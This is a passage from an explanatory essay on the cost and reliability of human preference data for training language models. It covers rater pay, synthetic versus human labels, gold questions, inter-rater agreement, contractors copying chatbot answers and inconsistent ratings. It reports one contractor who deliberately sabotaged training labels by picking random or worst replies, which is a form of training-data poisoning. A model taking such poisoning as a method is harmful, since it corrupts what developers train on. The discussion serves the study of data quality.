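The 60 per cent estimate comes from one person on one project, so it's a poor basis for a precise budget, but it does show that staff costs can rival the cost of labels. A data project typically needs skills in interface design, operations, machine learning and data analysis, which usually means at least three people. Three people who each cost the developer $250,000 a year would add $375,000 over six months of work on the dilemmas. That is almost as much as the raters earn at $20 an hour, but only a sixth of what they earn at $111. A developer paying for experts has less reason to economise on management, because it is a smaller share of the total and each hour wasted on a badly written instruction costs more.

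### Compared with computing power

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated revenue of the main labelling companies in 2024, including Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, with the total cost of the computing power used that year to train leading models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

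The ratio depends on what counts as compute. Zhu and Kang included only each model's final training run, leaving out data centres and earlier research. But they counted the data vendors' whole revenue, including any work for clients who were training something else. Their figure is a reasonable warning to budget for data as well as the training run, but it doesn't show that the industry spends more on people than on computers. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates total spending on data vendors at about $7 billion a year and describes trillions of dollars going into computing clusters. willdepue also predicts that data spending will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, assuming developers will need to expand data and compute together.

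Zhu and Kang also compared data and compute costs for individual models. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 examples for its reinforcement learning. At $100 an example, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, they estimated $60,000 for 600 examples, compared with $360 for compute.

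Zhu and Kang assume that human-made examples would cost $100 each, and neither developer is known to have paid that. The price is plausible for an hour of an expert's time but far too high for a quick judgement. In the $20 budget for the dilemmas, each item costs $4.17 for all five raters. At that price, MiniMax's examples would cost about $580,000, only slightly more than its compute. Zhu and Kang note that human data would still cost more if their price were ten times too high, and this holds in both cases. But the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how much skill each example needs.

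Kandpal and Raffel (2025) give a much larger ratio in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They put the cost of training data at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training for most of the 64 language models they studied, and at 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are based on what it would cost to hire people to rewrite from scratch all the text from which a model first learns language, so they don't cover contractors' alignment work. Developers took most of that text from the web without paying anyone.

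The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, while MIRI paid about three cents a word for its stories even after halving its rate. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000 to write, but one edition actually cost $32 million.

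Kandpal and Raffel use the result to argue that AI developers owe a great deal to the people whose writing they have used. Even at these wages, three of the ten companies they examined would owe more than their entire annual revenue. This argument is about fairness and doesn't help a developer decide whether to buy another thousand comparisons, because the developer already has the web text and the comparisons serve a different purpose.

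### The same money spent on people or on models

A developer can avoid most of the labour cost by having a model judge the answers. Earlier studies usually compared human and AI feedback on equal numbers of examples, which ignores the main attraction of AI feedback, its low price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared them on equal budgets instead.

The researchers priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on an earlier project that had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The estimate covers labour only, and at $20 an hour it would pay for just under four minutes of work. The researchers used existing human datasets rather than hiring anyone, and counted each example as costing $1.30, whatever it had originally cost.

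For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote conversations in the voices of randomly chosen characters, then wrote two replies to the last message. A larger model compared the replies 32 times, in random order, and the majority decided the winner. Each pair cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries of Reddit posts. Judging accounted for about 99 per cent of the cost, so fewer votes would have made the data cheaper.

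The researchers trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Because the smaller budgets paid for so few human comparisons, they added a $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 comparisons.

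Another AI judge scored each model by comparing its answers to 2,048 test prompts with the answers people had preferred in the original human datasets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's answer.

Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of the improvement in helpfulness came from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from a peak of 88 per cent to 79 per cent at $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that examples from a single small generator, labelled by a single judge, soon add little new information. As Olmo got worse, the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent, which a developer could easily monitor during training.

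The best source of human helpfulness data was HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by annotators following written guidelines. The first $1,000 worth made little difference, but the models kept improving as the amount grew. With $13,000 worth, Llama and Qwen did better than they ever had with synthetic data, though Olmo still did not. The gains had not clearly levelled off, so a developer with a larger budget might benefit more from human data.

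For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59 per cent with $13,000 of human comparisons, compared with 72 per cent for its best version trained on synthetic data. Buying a small amount of human data can also be worse than buying none. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41 per cent before training to 20 per cent after 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover.

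Mixing human and synthetic data also gave poor results. The researchers split $13,000 between the two, spending 95 to 99 per cent on human data. A 95 per cent share bought only 9,500 human comparisons, while the remaining $650 was enough for about 64,000 synthetic ones. For nearly every model and task, the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's mixed versions scored between 52 and 56 per cent on summaries.

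Human data also varied in quality. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it eventually left all three models worse than before. Comments get votes for being funny or visible as well as helpful, and they don't read like a chatbot's replies. Restricting the data to serious forums and large differences in votes didn't solve the problem.

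### How far the result goes

These results are good evidence that a small team with a few hundred dollars should start with synthetic data for ordinary tasks. That conclusion held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human comparison. The results are weaker evidence for what a large developer should do, because the models were small, including the one that wrote the synthetic data. A better generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, and larger models might learn either more or less from human data.

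The study also used one AI judge to label the synthetic data and another to mark the results, so models trained on AI labels would have an advantage if the two judges have similar preferences. Two of the researchers checked the marking judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one researcher 72 per cent of the time and with the other 76 per cent, while the researchers agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78 and 66 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another person, but the check was small and the researchers knew the study's aims.

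The marking instructions may have widened the gap on summaries. The judge had to rank concise, cleanly formatted summaries above fuller ones, and models trained on human summary data wrote answers that were, on average, more than twice as long as those from models trained on synthetic data.

Neither task involved moral judgement. Hakimi and colleagues came closer by asking whether German TikTok comments expressed hostility to immigrants or merely criticised immigration policy. They trained small classifiers on labels from either people or GPT-5.2. The people labelled 3,800 comments for $316, and GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 25,000 for $28, plus $6 to pick out relevant comments. The AI labels produced the better classifier in three of four cases. In one of those, accuracy rose from 0.73 with human labels to 0.77 with AI labels, on a 0-to-1 scale that weights hostile and harmless comments equally.

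These prices probably overstate the saving. The $316 comes from dividing the whole study's cost by the number of comments, but some comments had three or six raters and these 3,800 had only one. Dividing by the number of judgements gives about $194, which makes the human labels seven times as expensive as the AI labels rather than eleven.

The AI labels had less obvious drawbacks too. Classifiers trained on them were more confident when they were wrong, so a moderator who reviewed only the uncertain cases would miss more of their mistakes. Every AI labeller also marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The researchers could see this gap only because they had paid people to label some of the same comments.

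On moral questions, people's judgements may also be what the developer wants to learn about. A developer training a summariser can use any label that leads to good summaries. But a developer collecting judgements of white lies may want to know what people think of them, and a model's label is only a prediction of that. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models predict people's judgements poorly where opinion is divided, so AI feedback is most reliable on the clear cases, where the developer has least to learn.

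A developer could combine human and model labels for the 100,000 dilemmas more carefully than by splitting the money between them. A model could label them all for about $2,000, at two cents each. Suppose its repeated votes are split on 10,000 of them. Having five raters judge each of these would cost about $42,000 at $20 an hour. The developer should also send raters a random 2,000 of the remaining dilemmas, for another $8,000, because a model's votes can be unanimous on a question that divides people. If the raters often disagree with the model or with one another on this sample, the developer should send them more.

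The total is about $52,000, an eighth of the original $417,000. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test a plan like this, and they list small amounts of targeted human data as future work. The developer's staff would still have to write the instructions and check the results, as Hakimi and colleagues did when they gave GPT-5.2 the same guidelines as their raters. With so few labels to buy, the developer could afford better raters. Even at $111 an hour, the combined plan would cost about $280,000, less than having general raters judge every dilemma.

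## Choosing, checking and paying raters

Whatever a developer pays, some of the labels it buys will be unusable, and the share can be large. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people and language models can tell whether "they" means one person or several. The researchers paid 41 crowdworkers but had to disregard 23 of them. The crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

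### Screening and training

The cheapest way to screen raters is by their record on a platform. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling text with AI suggestions, used Prolific workers with an approval rating of at least 95 per cent, some college education and English as a first language. An approval rating is the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted. Requiring a high one excludes people whose work is often rejected, but clients reject very little. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined 712,930 submissions to studies on Prolific. Researchers approved 99.7 per cent of those completed without ChatGPT and 99.6 per cent of those where ChatGPT supplied part of the answer. A high rating is therefore almost no evidence that a worker does the work herself.

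Vendors interview applicants too, using AI avatars that assess technical depth. According to Bianet, the avatars also count "ums" and measure speaking pace, which matter little for grading written answers. Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, but that rate depends on how many people apply and doesn't show whether the interview picks the right ones. On Reddit, rejected applicants with doctorates and experience of AI work say they can't see why others were accepted.

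A test based on the actual task should work better. OpenAI screened its main group of InstructGPT contractors this way. A second group, hired without the test, agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the tested group. The test was meant to find people who were better at noticing harm, and it may have done so, but the people it selected were not obviously more consistent.

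For its 2022 helpfulness data, Anthropic instead selected its most prolific workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, as Chalkidis notes, did not filter them on agreement or any other direct measure of quality. High output may reflect skill, but it may also come from not reading the replies.

Training is meant to ensure that raters understand the instructions. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, gave students written guidelines and a video on labelling German restaurant reviews. The students had to mark the sentiment each sentence expressed about the food, service, ambience or price, and leave the other categories blank. Two students still marked "neutral" for every category a sentence didn't mention. This took extra work, so a test of effort would not have caught the mistake.

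The remedy is to check early batches. Donhauser's team had two experienced annotators label a separate set for reference, and they compared their answers after every 185 or so sentences. Where they kept disagreeing, they rewrote the guidelines. This catches misunderstandings, but it does little about raters who understand the task and don't make the effort to do it.

### Gold questions, second opinions and removal

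To catch those people, developers use gold questions, which have known answers and are hidden among the ordinary tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four passages on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Gold questions can expose a rater who clicks at random, although someone guessing on four two-way questions would still get them all right one time in 16.

They are much less useful for testing judgement. Suppose a developer tested raters on the earlier choice between calling a friend's dull novel wonderful and telling her the truth kindly. A rater who sincerely thought the friend needed encouragement would fail, and the developer would lose an honest rater for holding a minority view.

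With repeated labels, several people judge the same item and the developer takes the majority answer. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90 per cent of the time, for three times the price. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most of the raters share. If the two students who misread the restaurant guidelines had labelled the same sentences, they would have outvoted a third rater who had read the guidelines correctly.

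A reviewer can also check finished labels. One expert on the restaurant project reviewed the labels for 1,000 sentences, accepting 1,333 labels, revising 92 and deleting ten. But the expert had helped curate the original dataset, and someone who sees a plausible label first may accept it without forming a separate opinion. The 93 per cent acceptance rate is therefore weaker evidence of label quality than similar agreement with a second set of labels made from scratch would be.

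The last step is to remove a rater and discard her labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a public dataset of rated chatbot replies, reports removing annotators who were considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with the others. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones whose judgements are unusual. A developer can tell them apart only by reading the disputed items or asking the rater to explain her answers.

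### Measuring agreement

Developers usually summarise label quality with a measure of inter-rater agreement. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each mark 90 per cent of requests as harmless at random, without reading them, will agree about 82 per cent of the time.

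Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label.

The two researchers who checked the AI judge for Banerjee and colleagues agreed on 80 per cent of 50 helpfulness comparisons, with a κ of 0.58. If each of them preferred the trained model's answer 60 per cent of the time, they would both choose it by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases and both reject it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. Chance agreement would then be 52 per cent, and κ would be (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

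On summaries, the two researchers agreed 60 per cent of the time, with a κ of 0.21. These figures imply chance agreement of about 49.4 per cent, since (0.60 − 0.494) ÷ (1 − 0.494) = 0.21. κ fell by almost two thirds, although raw agreement fell by only a quarter. With only 50 comparisons, the margin of error on the 60 per cent is about 14 percentage points, so they may have agreed no more often than chance.

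One pair of raters can agree more often than another and still have a lower κ. Two AI judges in the same study agreed on 84 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, more than the two researchers did, but their κ was lower, at 0.44. Their chance agreement must have been about 71 per cent, which happens when both judges pick the same side most of the time.

Agreement on chatbot replies has often been modest. Anthropic's raters agreed with one another 63 per cent of the time on the 2022 helpfulness data, and InstructGPT's main group agreed 73 per cent of the time. If chance agreement was about 50 per cent, these rates correspond to κ values of about 0.26 and 0.45. The 2026 figures from Banerjee and colleagues fall on either side of these.

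Raters appear to agree much more in some recent datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 comparisons, has a κ of 0.89, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Specialists in science, code or particular languages labelled just over half of it, which may have helped. But the figure also depends on which labels went into the calculation.

*HelpSteer2* collected up to five ratings of each reply and kept the three that agreed best. After this and the removal of untrusted annotators, the weighted κ for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71. Some of that rise is automatic. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three answers would match, so keeping the best three would produce perfect agreement. *HelpSteer2* used a scale with more steps, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

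*Diverging Preferences* (2024) used individual annotators' answers to work out which reply each of them had preferred. The weighted κ for these preferences was 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per comparison. Preferences between replies are different from helpfulness ratings, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.71 has more than one cause. Still, a buyer who saw only the higher figure would greatly underestimate how much the raters had disagreed.

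### Paying for effort the developer can't see

A developer can see a rater's answers but not how hard she thought about them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work whose quality depends on hidden effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to alignment data.

In one version of their model, the rater chooses a level of effort θ between 0 and 1. On each comparison, she judges properly with probability θ and otherwise picks an answer at random. Each further increase in effort tires her more than the last. The developer hides n gold questions among the tasks, estimates θ from her answers to them, and pays her a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate is high enough. She picks the θ that best balances expected pay against effort, so the developer has to set the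 wage, the bonus and the pass mark to make that the θ it wants.

With more gold questions, a test measures a rater's accuracy more precisely, but it also becomes safer for her to aim just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and she works at θ = 0.9, so she gets 95 per cent of the gold questions right. With ten questions, she has about a 91 per cent chance of getting the bonus, and full effort would make it certain. With 100 questions, her chance is already about 99 per cent, so she has almost no reason to work harder.

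If a rater's effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether she would pass would shrink exponentially as the developer added gold questions. Liu and colleagues prove that when she adjusts her effort in response, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, and that no contract of this kind can guarantee a faster decrease. A developer with 100 gold questions would need more than 300 to halve the variance. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

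The model also implies that gold questions should have answers that are certain, because a wrong answer to a disputed question could come from carelessness or honest disagreement. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, so that raters treat them the same way.

To find such questions cheaply, the researchers took the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the human labels more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They then compared these questions with instructions common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. The hidden comparisons were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones, probably because anyone can spot an instruction.

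If the reward model confidently prefers flattery, raters who prefer honest answers will lose their bonus, and the developer will be paying people to repeat an old model's mistake. The researchers suggest having experts check the questions first, which should catch some of these cases.

The other difficulty is harder to avoid, because the two rules conflict. Gold questions have answers that are certain, which makes them easier than much of the other work. An experienced rater may work out that her bonus cannot depend on hard or divisive comparisons, and save her effort for the easy ones. The contract would then give her little reason to be careful with the comparisons where the developer most needs care.

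### Answers from a chatbot

The model only covers raters who either judge properly or guess. A rater can now also ask a chatbot, which will usually get the gold questions right.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, recording what they typed and pasted. It estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific had used AI for their written answers, compared with more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk, though all participants had approval ratings above 98 per cent. The estimates are based on behaviour such as pasting in whole answers, since the researchers couldn't see participants' other windows. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell but data quality got worse. A team that repeated the ETHICS exercise there today might well collect moral judgements generated by a chatbot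 instead of the workers' own.

Sehgal and colleagues obtained both the ChatGPT histories and the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering December 2022 to February 2026. About 68 per cent of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions, and 21 people made 64 per cent of the submissions it contributed to. Earlier estimates were often much higher because they came from single tasks that invite AI use. In 2023, for example, researchers estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used AI to summarise a text.

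The 1 per cent could be too low even for Prolific, since about three quarters of these people also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. It may be further off for alignment data, because ChatGPT use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and vendors now offer tasks that last for hours and pay accordingly. More than half of the affected submissions included AI answers to subjective questions, such as the person's own attitudes or preferences. About half involved a choice, a rating or another short answer. Prolific's AI detector doesn't check these, and a rater who asks ChatGPT which reply is better and clicks on it leaves no text for anyone to inspect.

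Vendors know that some raters use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor on an OpenAI project who said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. According to an internal document, reviewers should not use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, or explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their AI use. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They are not allowed to use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar.

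Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. But misuse is hard to confirm. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence"), which draws on interviews by New Scientist, quotes a contractor called Alice as saying that only the most careless people get caught, since anyone can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another contractor, Bob, had broken the rules himself before his employer promoted him to catch others. His best evidence came from software that took screenshots at random moments, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

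Academic researchers are no more certain what to do. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 of them, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI use. Among those who had noticed it, 57 per cent had excluded the affected answers, 39 per cent had blocked workers and 30 per cent had taken no action against anyone. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

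Raters who copy from a chatbot are a problem even though AI feedback does as well as human feedback on many ordinary tasks. A developer that wants AI feedback can buy it for far less than a person's wage, and it relies on human labels to find out where AI labels go wrong. If those human labels were copied from a chatbot, they will closely match the AI labels, and the developer may conclude that it no longer needs people. Agreement between raters will also rise, because two people who ask the same chatbot will usually get the same answer.

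Developers can limit raters' use of AI tools without banning it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let annotators use search engines and language models as long as they didn't rely on them fully and took responsibility for the final judgement. Annotators judging code were expected to have a model run the program and check the result. Such help is sensible when an answer can be right or wrong, but it defeats the purpose when the developer wants to know what people themselves think, for example about a white lie.

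### Deadlines and withheld pay

Contractors who break the rules often blame the terms they work under. Alice argued that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts, instead of very low pay for short projects that end without warning. Carol, another contractor in the same report, was terrified of losing her income over a mistake, so she first used AI to check her work against the guidelines and later put everything through it.

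A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria said the workforce also tripled on the project mentioned earlier, where the client cut task times and withheld pay for late work. Her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks, and she spent much of the remaining time refreshing the screen. The grading criteria kept changing, and team leaders, some of whom had "No DMs!" on their profiles, rarely answered questions about them.

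These terms work against the quality checks. A contractor may lose her pay if she reads a long answer twice but not if she skims it, so careful people have the most reason to leave. When the criteria change and nobody will explain them, even a conscientious rater can make the same mistake hundreds of times.

A few people deliberately sabotage the training. One contractor told Cox that they did this by either choosing replies at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That depends on how much of the data they supplied, and work on these platforms is unevenly spread. Among the people Sehgal and colleagues followed, the Gini coefficient for submissions was 0.575, where 0 means everyone does the same amount and 1 means one person does everything. One saboteur among the few contractors who produced most of the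 *WebGPT* data would have done real damage.

Even honest raters can have too much influence if a few of them supply most of the labels, because the reward model will learn their particular tastes. OpenAI tested for a related problem by dividing its InstructGPT contractors into five groups and training reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72 per cent of the time, and those of contractors in the remaining group 70 per cent. The drop is small, but all the contractors came from the same pool and had passed the same test.

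Vendors have responded mainly by monitoring contractors and removing offenders. The ChatGPT histories partly support this approach, because removing the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate of AI use from 1 to 0.4 per cent. But monitoring has also contributed to legal claims against vendors. In April 2026, Mercor faced several class actions after a security breach exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers. The same month, according to Bianet, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims including unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring.

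The evidence that bad conditions produce bad data is mostly testimony from contractors, and those who have broken a rule have a motive to blame the employer. A vendor could test the claim fairly easily by giving a random half of its contractors more time and comparing the two halves' accuracy on gold questions. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to believe the contractors' basic claim, since people who lose money by being careful will probably be less careful.

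### Three psychiatrists

One might hope that well-paid experts would solve much of this, since they have professional standards and reputations and know what a good answer looks like. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree with one another.

Three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, which produced 8,640 ratings. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice cases.

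The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. The eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still not good. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

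The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clear a reply was about the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

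Jafari and colleagues concluded that the disagreement came mainly from different professional frameworks. The lenient psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. The strict one cared most about how people in different cultures and circumstances would receive it. The third worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. All three positions are defensible, and an average score of 3 for boundaries would represent neither the strict standard nor the lenient one.

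Three psychiatrists are enough to show that qualified experts can disagree this much, but not how often they do. They also had to judge single replies, without the history and body language they would have with a patient. Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. If the rubric had asked "Does the reply state that it comes from an AI?", all three would probably have given the same answer almost every time. They would still have disagreed about whether a good reply needs that statement, but the developer would have known what the dispute was about and could have settled it openly.

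The developer could also get high agreement by training all three to apply the strict standard, or by hiring only psychiatrists who already held it. Another such psychiatrist would then give nearly the same scores, but the labels could still be wrong, just as two students can both wrongly label a sentence about soup as neutral about the ambience. A model trained on the strict labels would learn to remind every user that it is not a professional. Agreement between raters can't show whether that reminder helps someone who is suicidal or drives her away. To find out, the developer would need to know what happened to people who received it.

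## What one person's rating records

The three psychiatrists could explain their scores when researchers asked, but a contractor who compares chatbot replies all day usually leaves only a record of her clicks. The developer treats each click as a report of a preference she already held. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this assumes she has a preference between the two replies and that the task captures it. Most research has assumed both and focused on how to combine many people's answers.

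### Four things a choice could mean

Suppose a careful contractor again picks Reply B, which recommends telling the friend that her novel is dull. The contractor may have a stable preference for honesty between friends. If so, she thought the same last year and would pick B however the developer worded the question. Her answers to related questions would be consistent with this one, and her choice would help predict what she does when her own friends write novels.

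She may instead have constructed her preference while reading. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no existing ranking, so they build one from whatever seems relevant at the time. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that the same people can choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher number. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can change a choice. More people chose a plan for fighting a disease when they read that it would save 200 of 600 people than when they read that 400 would die. The contractor might likewise pick B if the prompt emphasizes the literary agents and A if it emphasizes the friend's nerves. Her constructed preference still carries some information, because she cares about both.

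A rater may also have no opinion at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones, as if many people had answered at random. Later researchers called such answers non-attitudes and suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. The contractors who watched robot clips in 2017 could decline to compare them, but many rating screens require an answer.

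Finally, an ambiguous question may distort the rating. In "Which reply is more helpful?", "helpful" could mean informative, comforting or easy to act on. A contractor who takes it to mean comforting may pick A, even though she would tell her own friend the truth. Confusing rating scales and screen layouts can distort ratings in similar ways.

Stable preferences are worth training on, and so are constructed ones, up to a point. A rater who picks B under three quarters of the wordings, for example, has a weak preference for B. The developer should discard non-attitudes and rewrite faulty questions. But a single click looks the same in all four cases, so the developer has to ask the rater again to find out which one applies.

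Asking a rater to repeat the same comparisons gives a rough measure of how often she has a settled view. If she has one on a share q of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest, she will repeat her own answer with probability q + (1 − q)/2. A rater who agrees with herself 80 per cent of the time would then have a settled view on only 60 per cent of the comparisons. One large gap in the test is that it can't detect a rater who consistently misreads the question. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will give the same answer every time, and it takes an interview or a comparison between groups of raters to discover the misreading.

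### The same person, asked again

Few datasets contain two scores from the same rater for the same item. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that come close, PluriHarms and PRISM. PluriHarms contains harm scores from 100 Americans. PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains conversations with 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and focuses on subjects on which people and cultures disagree.

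PRISM's participants came from 75 countries. Before talking to an AI, each wrote a few sentences on how one should behave. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project that reuses the data, a participant then typed an opening message, up to four models replied, and she placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to her. She then continued the conversation with the model she had scored highest.

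Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items with nearly the same meaning that the same person had scored separately. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of requests. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap between a rater's scores may reflect good judgement. In each of the other three pairs, the two requests asked for the same thing in different words. On these, 17 per cent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points, and another 12.5 per cent by 16 to 30.

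In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. A participant can reasonably give different scores to different replies, although many of these replies may have differed very little. A wider count of about 44,000 PRISM pairs gives an inconsistency rate of 55 per cent. That count probably includes many different replies to the same prompt, since participants scored up to four at once, so the rate is weak evidence of how often people contradict themselves.

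One PRISM participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same polite greeting and offer of help each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because it's hard to imagine a view of the greeting that would produce all three scores. But the slider also decided which model she would talk to next, and other replies may have been on the screen. She might have given the 10 because she preferred another reply, in which case the inconsistency came partly from the task.

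In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both ask how to make a reactor dangerous, but most people don't know what boron does there, and "maximise power output" could sound like ordinary engineering.

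About 24 per cent of raters scored the two wordings of the reactor request more than 30 points apart, and the average was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22 per cent of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages differed by only a point. The differences between the app scores cancelled out, so hiring more raters would have helped there, but for the reactor requests it would only have measured the two different averages more precisely.

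To find out what caused the contradictions, the researchers manually sorted the 44 PRISM cases where the prompt, reply and model were identical.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting and a polite reply | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
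| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

Forty-four cases are too few to give reliable percentages. The researchers also considered the type of content when they sorted the cases, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They looked only at people who had contradicted themselves, but someone with no opinion can give the same score twice by luck or habit, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The classification is most useful for illustrating how different the causes of these contradictions can be.

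### When the inconsistent raters leave

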